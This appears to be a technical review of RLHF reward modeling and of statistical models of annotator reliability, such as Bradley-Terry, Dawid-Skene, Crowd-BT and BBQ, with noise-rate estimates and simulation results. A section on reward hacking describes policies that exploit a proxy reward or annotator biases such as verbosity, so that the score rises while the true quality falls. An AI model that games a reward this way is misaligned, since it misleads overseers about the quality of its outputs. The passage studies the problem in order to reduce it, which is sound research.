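# Modeling annotator reliability in pairwise preference data for reward learning

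## From preference labels to a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models and other AI systems using judgments about which of two outputs is better. Developers use it because many of the qualities they want, such as helpfulness or tact, are hard to write down as a rule but much easier to recognize in a comparison. The judgments come from annotators, who may be paid workers, volunteers, experts, or other AI models. Developers use these judgments to fit a reward model, a network that gives any output a numerical score, and then train the system to produce outputs with high scores.

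Annotators differ in care, skill and motive, but the standard method treats every label alike. Models of annotator reliability jointly estimate the reward and how closely each annotator's labels match an assumed true preference. Whether this helps depends on what kind of errors the labels contain and how those errors affect later optimization.

### One comparison, start to finish

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) follow a real comparison from PRISM, a public dataset in which users scored answers from several language models. The user asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. Training keeps only the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$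 and the other answer $y_l$. The label does not record whether the user preferred GPT-4's answer because it was right, because it was longer or because it sounded careful.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and add one that produces a single number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects these scores to the labels. It makes the chance that one answer beats another a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

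$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the Ramaphosa answer scores 1 point above the Zuma answer, the model predicts that the Ramaphosa answer wins 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so we can learn only differences in reward from comparisons.

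Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

over the $n$ comparisons. Take again a pair with a score gap of 1. A label that agrees with the gap adds 0.31 to the sum, and a reversed label adds 1.31. The slopes differ too: the reversed label pulls on the gap with a strength of 0.73, against 0.27 for the correct one. A wrong label therefore does the most damage on pairs that the model already had right with some confidence. Nothing in the formula depends on who gave the label.

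*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which the Bradley-Terry formula holds. Every answer has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each of the two answers and picks the one with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, independently from one comparison to the next. The choices of an annotator drawn at random then follow Bradley-Terry probabilities. Under these assumptions, all annotators' errors have the same spread and are independent of one another. Reliability models such as Crowd-BT, which gives each annotator an individual chance of reporting the true preference, relax the equal-spread condition but mostly keep independence.

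Sun and colleagues also note that reward modeling data are sparse. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models, ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million votes, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. In reward modeling, by contrast, a given answer typically appears in only one comparison. If that comparison is mislabeled, there is no second vote on the same pair to correct it, so any correction has to come from labels on similar pairs, through the features the network has learned.

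The last step trains the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy and writes as $\pi$. It should earn a high score without straying far from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\tau$ controls how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is trustworthy only for answers similar to those that annotators compared.

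Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, measuring each probability against the one the starting model assigns. Its loss is the logistic loss above with $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ in place of the score, where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model.

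### When the score and the goal come apart

The learned reward is a proxy for the true reward, the quality that developers want more of. Reward hacking occurs when optimization raises the learned reward while the true reward stalls or falls. Measuring this requires checking the true reward repeatedly, and human judgment is too expensive for that.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around the cost by letting a large reward model play the part of the humans. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They fitted smaller proxy reward models to those labels and then optimized against the proxies in two ways: with reinforcement learning, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score first rose and then fell as optimization against the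 proxy went on. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, it followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve is a parabola. The gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less hacking. In their experiments a KL penalty worked like stopping early: it halted the policy sooner on the same curve and did not lift the curve.

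In this experiment, the answer with the higher gold score always won, so the gold model's labels contained no mistakes. Reward hacking still occurred because a small proxy trained on limited data misjudges some answers, and optimization exploits those errors. Better labels can therefore reduce reward hacking, but even perfect labels would not eliminate it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also analyze the case in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise. If the gold reward is normally distributed and the noise is either normal or confined to a narrow range, selecting harder for a high proxy score always increases the expected gold reward, but by less than the proxy score increases. A decline in gold reward requires errors that align in some way with what the optimization selects for.

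A proxy that overstates every reward by the same constant is harmless because it still ranks all answers correctly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute reward hacking to features that the policy can easily produce and that correlate with approval in the training data, such as length or agreement with the user. DPO is also subject to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the 2022 reinforcement-learning formula to DPO-type methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the true reward, and found that it described them well.

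In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how much the quantity and quality of labels matter. In their theory, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. Because of the logarithm, adding comparisons increases the gain slowly. Their experiments ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, over which $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only about 40%. When they replaced the clean labels with labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them, the same trend held with a slightly looser fit. This result is encouraging for noise that is independent from one comparison to the next, but it provides little evidence about errors that many annotators share.

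### Four ways for a label to go astray

A label's error can be measured against the average judgment that people would reach with enough time, knowledge and attention. A single label can differ from that judgment because the annotator misread, misclicked, or would have answered differently on another day. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 683 pairs of near-identical items in PRISM, each pair scored by the same person, and found that the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 pairs. One annotator scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They argue that many such answers reflect no preference at all, which a model of random slips describes fairly well. But they also found, in a second dataset, that less consistent annotators rated prompts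 as less harmful, by about 13 points on average, so slips do not always cancel out.

Low skill or carelessness is a trait of the annotator, so it affects many of their labels. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared two groups of annotators on the same 209 pairs, with "same quality" as a third option. Highly educated internal annotators with several rounds of training agreed with GPT-4 on 64% of the pairs, while annotators hired from the general public agreed on 44%. GPT-4's verdicts are not ground truth, so the 20-point gap measures agreement with GPT-4 and reflects skill only indirectly. Still, reliability models are meant to detect this kind of difference.

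Other errors come from the task more than from any one annotator. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity bias, where longer answers look more helpful, and confidence bias, where annotators prefer a fluent wrong answer. If most annotators share a bias on the same comparisons, collecting more labels only makes the wrong answer look more certain, and an annotator who resists the bias looks unreliable. A policy can also exploit these biases by writing longer or more confident answers.

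Finally, a label may differ from the average because it accurately reflects the annotator's own preference. For example, some readers want more detailed answers than others. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on a line of language research that traces disagreement to ambiguous text and plural values as well as to measurement error. Lowering the weight of labels that reflect real differences in preference gives some people's preferences less influence.

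A single label looks the same in all four cases. Asking the same person again reveals slips, and comparing people on shared items reveals poor skill if the others are mostly right. Agreement rates do not reveal an error that annotators share, and a difference in values can look exactly like poor skill.

### What the published noise rates measure

The figure of 20 to 40% noisy labels comes from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They call a label noisy if it contradicts the ground truth, for example a domain expert's preference. The rates they collect from earlier papers are 19 to 37% for humans, 15 to 41% for AI judges, and 21 to 37% for reward models.

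The human range of 19% to 37% comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which contains no ground truth. The figures are rates of disagreement between two human labelers, who agreed on 81% of votes when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included. The labelers were mostly graduate students, classed as experts in that study, rather than the crowd workers that Gao, Alon and Metzler describe. Disagreement between two people also overstates the error of either. If every pair had one right answer and both labelers erred independently at the same rate $e$, they would disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, so a disagreement rate of 19% would mean an error rate of about 11%.

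Even that assumes every disagreement involves an error. In MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs, often for reasons other than carelessness. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 27% of labels are expected to go against a score gap of 1. That formula alone produced the 33.6% of reversed labels in the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, which had no bad annotators. A rate between 20 and 40 percent is normal for close comparisons.

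Other estimates rely on a model in place of a second annotator. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels which a classifier's predictions contradict, on five public datasets:

| Dataset | Annotators | Flagged labels |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | humans and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | humans | 3.6% |
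| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | humans | 39.0% |
| SHP | humans | 47.8% |

The spread is too wide for annotator quality alone to explain. Pan and colleagues model the label of each answer on its own. They count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, about twice its 161,000 training pairs, so each answer apparently entered separately as "chosen" or "rejected". A mediocre answer that beat a bad one would then look mislabeled even though the comparison was correct. The dataset also seems hard in itself. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair are much more similar than those in other datasets, and that reward models trained on it drift toward 50-50 predictions sooner when noise is added.

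New labels match the original ones about as often as annotators agree with each other. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), humans who relabeled a human-verified set without AI tools matched the original labels 76 to 81% of the time. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement near 80% among humans and above 90% among AI judges. The higher agreement among AI judges doesn't necessarily mean they make fewer errors, since judges with the same bias also agree.

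Few studies check preference labels against a known true reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) did so for two datasets of human preferences over simulated robot-hand movements, and found that 60% and 55% of labels contradicted the reward built into the task. Random labels would contradict it half the time. Annotators who contradict it more often than that are probably judging by something other than the programmed reward, and treating their labels as noise hides this.

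Gao, Alon and Metzler corrupted preference labels in simulation, trained policies with DPO, and found that added noise did more harm when the noise rate was already high. Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The three types of noise they tested did similar harm at equal rates, but none of them simulated annotators who all favor the same irrelevant feature.

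### Which datasets say who gave the label

A reliability model needs data that shows which labels came from the same annotator. According to *PEARL* (2026), PRISM and OpenAssistant keep user IDs, while Chatbot Arena collects anonymous votes without persistent IDs. However, LMSYS (2023), which built the Arena, released 33,000 Arena conversations from April to June 2023, each with an anonymized user ID. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that PRISM and the newer Community Alignment dataset include extensive information about their users.

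Knowing which annotator gave each label is not enough to estimate reliability well. In PRISM, people scored answers to prompts they had written themselves, so two annotators seldom judged the same pair, and any estimate of their reliability has to rely on the reward model. Community Alignment has 3,603 annotators in five countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the dataset's instructions as asking for personal opinion instead of adherence to a rubric, which makes disagreement part of the design. The median annotator there made 67 comparisons. Even if the right answers to all 67 were known, the measured accuracy of someone who is right 80% of the time would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

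## Reliability as the chance of a correct label

If we knew the right answer to every comparison, we could measure an annotator's accuracy by counting correct labels. Usually we have only the labels, so we must estimate both the right answers and the accuracies from them. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to do this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, using patient records, where observers make errors and the patient's true response may be unknown. Their model later became a standard tool for crowdsourcing, where many annotators hired over the internet label the same items. Crowd-BT combines it with the Bradley-Terry model.

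### Estimating answers and accuracies together

In the Dawid-Skene model, every item has one true label, which nobody observes. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each label when each label is the true one. For a choice between two answers, the matrix has four entries. An imaginary annotator who leans toward whichever answer comes first might have this one:

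| | Says "first" | Says "second" |
|---|---|---|
| First answer is better | 95% | 5% |
| Second answer is better | 40% | 60% |

The model assumes that these percentages are the same for every item, regardless of difficulty. It also assumes conditional independence, which means that once the true label is known, one annotator's error doesn't help predict another's.

Let $\mu_k(l,c)$ be the chance that annotator $k$ gives label $c$ when the true label is $l$, and let $z_{kj}$ be the label that annotator $k$ gave to item $j$. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, write out the EM algorithm for the case in which all labels are equally likely beforehand. The E-step uses the current confusion matrices to compute the probability that item $j$ has true label $l$:

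$$q_j(l) = \frac{\prod_{k} \mu_k(l,z_{kj})}{\sum_{l'} \prod_{k} \mu_k(l',z_{kj})}$$

The products run over the annotators who labeled item $j$. The M-step uses these probabilities to re-estimate each matrix:

$$\mu_k(l,c) = \frac{\sum_{j} q_j(l)\,\mathbb{1}[z_{kj}=c]}{\sum_{j} q_j(l)}$$

The sums run over the items that annotator $k$ labeled. The numerator is the expected number of those items that have true label $l$ and received label $c$, and the denominator is the expected number that have true label $l$. If we knew the true labels, both would be ordinary counts. The algorithm repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

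Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" way to reach the maximum likelihood estimates, the values that make the observed labels most probable. No round of EM can make the labels less probable, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the algorithm may stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The result therefore depends on the starting point, which is often the majority vote on each item.

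Many applications replace the matrix with a single number, $p_k$, the chance that annotator $k$ gives the right label, regardless of which label is right. The M-step then sets $p_k$ to the average probability that the annotator's labels are right.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo judge the same 20 comparisons. They all agree on 12. Cleo disagrees with the other two on 5, Ben on 2 and Ana on 1. Counting agreement with the majority gives starting accuracies of 95% for Ana, 90% for Ben and 75% for Cleo. On the comparison where Ana disagrees with the other two, the first E-step gives Ben and Cleo's answer only a 59% probability of being right. That raises Ana's estimated accuracy slightly and lowers theirs. By the third E-step, the probability has fallen to 47%, so Ana's answer is now more likely to be right. The accuracies settle near 98%, 86% and 71%, and the probability that Ana's answer is right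 settles at 79%.

The information comes from how often each pair of annotators agrees. If two annotators have accuracies $p$ and $p'$ and err independently, they agree at a rate of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p'-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Ana and Ben agree on 17 of the 20 comparisons, Ana and Cleo on 14, and Ben and Cleo on 13. These three rates determine the three accuracies, provided the annotators are better than chance on average. Zhang and colleagues use this calculation to start the EM algorithm for the single-accuracy model. The calculation assumes that the annotators make mistakes independently. If Ana and Ben made the same mistakes, they would agree more often, and both would look more accurate than they are.

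An estimate can also get stuck. If Ana had always agreed with the majority, the majority vote would have given her an accuracy of 100%. The next E-step would treat all her labels as certain, and the next M-step would return 100% again, as would every later one. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) prevents this by keeping every estimated accuracy slightly above 0% and slightly below 100%.

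### How much one vote weighs

With two equally likely labels, the E-step amounts to a weighted vote. A label from an annotator with accuracy $p_k$ is $p_k/(1-p_k)$ times as likely if it is right as if it is wrong. Because the annotators err independently, these ratios multiply, and their logarithms add. Each annotator's vote therefore has a weight equal to the log-odds of that annotator's accuracy:

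$$w_k = \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that no other way of combining the votes makes fewer errors when the accuracies are known and the errors are independent. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, studied the case where the accuracies are unknown.

An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20. One who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so five of them have a combined weight of 2.03. If the first annotator disagrees with the other five, the model gives the first annotator's label a 54% probability of being correct. A sixth 60% annotator who agreed with the five would make the other label more likely. An annotator who guesses at random has a weight of 0, and one who is wrong more often than right has a negative weight, so their vote counts for the opposite answer.

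If all annotators are equally accurate, their votes get equal weight, and a simple majority vote is the best rule. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses this result to justify majority voting over repeated answers from one language model. This justification holds only if the errors in those answers are independent, which seems unlikely when the model has learned something wrong.

Over many items, a difference in accuracy matters more than the weights suggest. Berend and Kontorovich show that the chance of a wrong verdict falls roughly exponentially in

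$$\Phi = \sum_k \left(p_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) w_k$$

An annotator with 90% accuracy adds 0.88 to this sum, and one with 60% accuracy adds 0.04. By this measure, one annotator at 90% contributes as much as about 22 at 60%, although a single vote from the more accurate annotator has only 5.4 times the weight. Annotators at 60% are often wrong, so many of their votes cancel each other out.

These calculations assume that each annotator's accuracy is known. For the median annotator in Community Alignment, an estimate of 80% could easily be off by 5 percentage points. The weight is 1.39 at 80% accuracy, 1.10 at 75%, and 1.73 at 85%. An annotator with a perfect score on a handful of test questions would get an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich find that no rule is best in every case when accuracies are estimated. For small samples, they study a cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus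 one half, which cannot exceed 0.5. This limit makes the rule safer but keeps it from taking full advantage of one very good annotator.

### Dawid-Skene against the majority vote

The model can improve most on the majority vote when a few annotators are good and many are bad. In a crowd of 5 perfect annotators and 95 guessers, the majority would be right only about 70% of the time. The 5 always agree with one another, and the EM algorithm can use this to find them. But Gao and Zhou also show that the majority vote is more robust than the model when annotators don't behave as the model assumes.

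Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on five real datasets. They used full confusion matrices and started the EM algorithm from the majority vote:

| Task | Labels per item | Error, majority vote | Error, Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 39 | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 10 | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Document quality | 4.6 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Dog breeds | 9.1 | 19.6% | 16.7% |
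| Relevance of search results | 5.8 | 26.9% | 15.7% |

The error fell by between 3 and 13 percentage points. But all five datasets had several labels per item, while a typical pair in reward modeling has one. With one label per item, the single-accuracy model can't learn anything. The E-step assigns each label a probability $p_k$ of being correct, and the M-step averages these probabilities, which leaves $p_k$ at its starting value.

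### Crowd-BT

Even if nobody compares the same pair twice, comparisons overlap when the same items appear in different pairs. If essay A beats essay B, and B beats essay C, then A probably beats C. A Dawid-Skene model that treats each pair as a separate item doesn't use this information. It also has too much to estimate, since 491 documents form 120,295 pairs.

Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, gives each item a score and lets the scores connect the pairs. Annotator $k$ has a quality $\eta_k$, the probability that this person agrees with the true preference:

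$$\eta_k = P(k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j \mid i \text{ is truly preferred to } j)$$

Let $d$ be the score of item $i$ minus the score of item $j$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $i$ is truly preferred with probability $\sigma(d)$, and $j$ with probability $\sigma(-d)$. There are two ways for annotator $k$ to choose $i$: $i$ is preferred and the annotator reports it correctly, or $j$ is preferred and the annotator gets it wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives

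$$P(k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \eta_k\,\sigma(d) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-d)$$

The "true preference" in this formula can change from one comparison to the next, and it sometimes favors the lower-scoring item. Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016) stress in *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* that a fully reliable annotator, with $\eta_k=1$, considers each pair carefully but doesn't always pick the better item, and that this annotator's inconsistencies come from how close the items are.

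The formula gives these chances of choosing the item with the higher score:

| Quality $\eta_k$ | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 3 | Very large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 68% | 86% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 5% | 0% |

At a quality of 1, Crowd-BT is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At 0.5, the annotator is guessing, so the probability of each label is the same whatever the scores are, and the labels have no effect on the scores. At 0, the annotator reliably reports the opposite of the true preference, perhaps out of malice or because they misunderstood which end of the scale is which. Crowd-BT then treats each label as if a perfect annotator had given the reverse, so these labels are as useful as correct ones.

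In the row for 0.9, the annotator gets one comparison in ten wrong even when the difference is enormous, which is the model's strongest assumption. This describes misclicks and lapses of attention well, but the sensitivity model better fits someone who struggles only with close comparisons. The 10% floor also limits the penalty for any single contradictory label, as some robust losses do.

All annotators have the same value in the column for a gap of 0, so we can't use labels on evenly matched items to tell who is reliable. Estimates of annotator quality therefore depend on comparisons with a clear winner.

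### Fitting the scores and the qualities

Crowd-BT chooses the scores and qualities that make the observed labels most probable, but sometimes no such choice exists. Suppose items A and B sometimes beat each other, and so do C and D, but A and B have won every comparison against C and D. Raising the scores of A and B and lowering those of C and D always makes the labels more probable, so the gap between the two pairs grows without limit.

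Chen and colleagues solve this by adding a virtual item. Every real item has one win and one loss against it, both reported by an imaginary perfect annotator. With $s_i$ for the score of item $i$ and $s_0$ for that of the virtual item, this adds the following term to the log-likelihood:

$$\lambda \sum_i \big[\log \sigma(s_0 - s_i) + \log \sigma(s_i - s_0)\big]$$

If an item's score is far from the virtual item's score $s_0$, either its win or its loss against the virtual item becomes very improbable. The term therefore pulls all scores toward $s_0$, with a strength set by $\lambda$. This pull matters most when few distinct pairs have labels.

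The fitting then alternates between finding the best scores with the qualities held fixed and finding the best qualities with the scores held fixed. As with Dawid-Skene, the result can depend on the starting values. Chen and colleagues recommend starting with every quality at 1, which makes the first set of scores an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. If most annotators are good, these scores are roughly right, and annotators who often contradict them lose influence.

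If most annotators are wrong more often than right, the same procedure starts with scores that put the items in roughly the reverse order. The good annotators contradict these scores, so the next step gives them a low quality and reverses their labels. Further rounds reinforce the mistake, because reversing all the scores and replacing each quality $\eta_k$ with $1-\eta_k$ fits the annotators' labels equally well.

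Gold questions can prevent this. An annotator who gets 4 of 5 right starts with a quality of 0.8. Where no expert answers exist, Chen and colleagues suggest using pairs that more than 10 annotators have judged and on which at least 90% agree. Such questions are cheap, but their answers are correct only if the majority is right, so they can't be used to detect errors that most annotators share.

### Choosing the next pair and annotator

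Crowd-BT can also choose which comparison to collect next and which annotator to ask. It keeps a probability distribution for each item's score and each annotator's quality. For every combination of two items and one annotator, it computes how much the answer is expected to change these distributions, then selects the combination with the largest expected change. A constant $\gamma$ sets how much weight to give to learning about the annotator relative to learning about the items.

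With $\gamma=0$, the method gives no weight to learning about annotators. In simulations, its accuracy rose quickly but later fell because bad annotators kept getting work. With $\gamma=30$, the method used too many early labels to test annotators.

On real comparisons of how hard texts are to read, active selection reached 90% of the best accuracy with 400 labels, while random selection needed 2,150. But the best accuracy was only 0.684, so 90% of it is 0.616, not far above the 0.5 that random guessing gives. The 400-label result also used $\gamma=0$, the setting that ignores learning about annotators. Learning about annotators did help in reaching 98% of the best accuracy, which took 1,400 labels with $\gamma=5$, 1,850 with $\gamma=0$, and 7,250 with random selection.

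Chen, Jiao and Lin criticize this selection rule as a heuristic without a clearly defined goal. Their own rule picks the comparison expected to improve the accuracy of the final ranking the most.

### What the simulations found

Chen and colleagues simulated 100 objects, 100 annotators and 4,000 labels, made up of 400 pairs with 10 labels each. They varied the average quality of the annotators and measured accuracy as the share of object pairs that the estimated scores put in the right order:

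| Mean quality | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, all presumed perfect | Crowd-BT, five gold questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.918 | 0.917 |
| 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.333 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |
| 0.166 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.878 |

With a very good crowd, Crowd-BT is less than two percentage points more accurate than the Bradley-Terry model. At a mean annotator quality of 0.667, it raises accuracy from 0.800 to 0.869. At a mean quality of 0.500, good and bad annotators cancel out in the Bradley-Terry model, but Crowd-BT follows the good annotators and reverses the labels of the bad ones. This raises accuracy from 0.542 to about 0.850. Below 0.500, Crowd-BT's result depends on its starting point.

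At a mean quality of 0.333, Crowd-BT's accuracy is 0.109, far worse than guessing, if it starts by treating every annotator as perfect. It finds nearly the right order but in reverse, so flipping the ranking would give an accuracy of 0.891. With five gold questions per annotator, accuracy is 0.897. Five answers give only a rough estimate of one annotator's quality, with a standard error of about 20 percentage points, but the answers from 100 annotators together are enough to determine which end of the ranking is the top.

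Another simulation, with a mean quality of 0.667, varied how the 4,000 labels were spread. The results below are for $\lambda=0.1$:

| Design | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 pairs, 1 label each | 0.849 | 0.955 |
| 400 pairs, 10 labels each | 0.803 | 0.893 |
| 200 pairs, 20 labels each | 0.745 | 0.793 |

The best design in the simulation never repeats a pair, and Crowd-BT recovers the annotators' qualities well under it, with a correlation of 0.956 between estimated and true values. Accurate estimates there don't require repeated labels, which are rare in reward modeling. But each object in the simulation appears in 80 comparisons on average. A typical answer in reward modeling appears in one, so only the network's learned features can connect the annotators.

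These simulations also favor Crowd-BT because the simulated annotators make the kind of error it is built to correct. Each one errs at a fixed rate, independently of the others and regardless of how close the two objects are. The results show that the fitting procedure works when these assumptions hold, but not whether real annotators behave this way.

### What happened with real annotators

For a test with real people, Chen and colleagues used 491 documents that experts had already graded from 1 to 12 for reading difficulty. On a crowdsourcing platform, 624 annotators in the United States and Canada saw passages from two documents at a time and chose the harder one. Each annotator could give at most 40 judgments. Together they made 12,728 comparisons, about 20 per person.

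At $\lambda=1$, the best setting for three of the four methods, they ordered the following shares of document pairs correctly:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair, then Bradley-Terry | 0.6688 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.6815 |
| Bradley-Terry with a separate noise level for each annotator | 0.6862 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.6978 |

Crowd-BT is 1.6 percentage points more accurate than Bradley-Terry. It corrects about one in twenty of the pairs that Bradley-Terry puts in the wrong order, but still gets 30% of all pairs wrong. The advantage holds at every tested value of $\lambda$, from 0.1 to 50, though it shrinks to 0.6 points at 50.

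The gain was small partly because these annotators were mostly good. The fitted model rated about half of them as perfect, and the gain was about the same for a simulated crowd with a mean quality of 0.909. It may also have been small because many of the remaining errors aren't specific to particular annotators. Some passages may represent their documents poorly, and readers may misjudge difficulty in the same way. A single reliability score for each annotator can't fix either problem.

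Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, added simulated spammers to the same reading data, up to one per real annotator. Each spammer always called the first passage harder. When the passages are in random order, such a spammer is right about half the time, so Crowd-BT should give them a quality near 0.5 and ignore them. But Crowd-BT's accuracy fell as spammers were added, probably because some spammers, who judged only 22 pairs each, were right well over half the time by chance and looked reliable.

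FactorBT, the paper's own method, was the one that stayed stable. It assumes that an annotator sometimes compares the items and sometimes reacts to an irrelevant feature, such as position on the screen, and it estimates how strongly each person reacts. A full Dawid-Skene confusion matrix can also represent a preference for the first answer, but Crowd-BT cannot, because it reduces the matrix to one number. In a test on search engines, Crowd-BT even rated the worse engine higher at some levels of spam, while plain Bradley-Terry did not. FactorBT is limited because someone has to list the irrelevant features in advance.

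*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) presents BBQ, a model in which annotator $r$ follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability $q_r$ and otherwise flips a coin. This is Crowd-BT with $\eta_r = (1+q_r)/2$, so $\eta_r$ can't fall below 0.5. The bound prevents a good annotator from being modeled as one who reverses every answer, but it also means BBQ can't extract information from an annotator who does.

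BBQ also returns to the EM algorithm. The E-step computes the probability that a given label was a real judgment and not a coin flip. For an annotator with $q_r=0.8$, this probability is 88% if the current scores give the chosen item a 95% chance of winning, and 29% if they give it a 5% chance. The M-step weights each label by this probability when it updates the scores, and updates $q_r$ by averaging the probabilities for that annotator's labels, with a correction for small samples. Each round improves the fit, and there is no step size to tune.

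Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer compared BBQ with Crowd-BT and with a Bradley-Terry model that treats all annotators alike. They repeatedly drew random samples of annotators and checked how often each method put the same item first as a reference ranking did:

| Data | Equal annotators | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image compression, screened annotators | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Image compression, unscreened annotators | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
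| Image compression, both groups | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |
| HUMAINE, comparisons of language models | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.5% |

Modeling reliability helped a lot with the unscreened annotators, some of whom agreed with the final ranking less than half the time. It made little difference with annotators who had passed checks of their eyesight and displays. All three methods did far better with screened annotators, so in this study screening helped more than any statistical correction.

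On HUMAINE, Crowd-BT did much worse than the model that ignores annotator differences. Aczel and colleagues suspect that Crowd-BT struggles when each annotator gives few labels. Most annotators in the image study gave few, and the crowdsourced ones gave fewer than 40 each. Aczel and colleagues also used a simplified version of Crowd-BT from Google Research, so the original method might have done better.

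Identifying the best item is also a narrow test. The three methods were almost equal at ordering all the items. On the combined image data, Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 when they are identical, was 0.9205 when annotators were treated as equal, 0.9210 for Crowd-BT and 0.9211 for BBQ. Two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that offers this kind of ranking and paid for the image study.

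## Reliability as sensitivity, and what comparisons can identify

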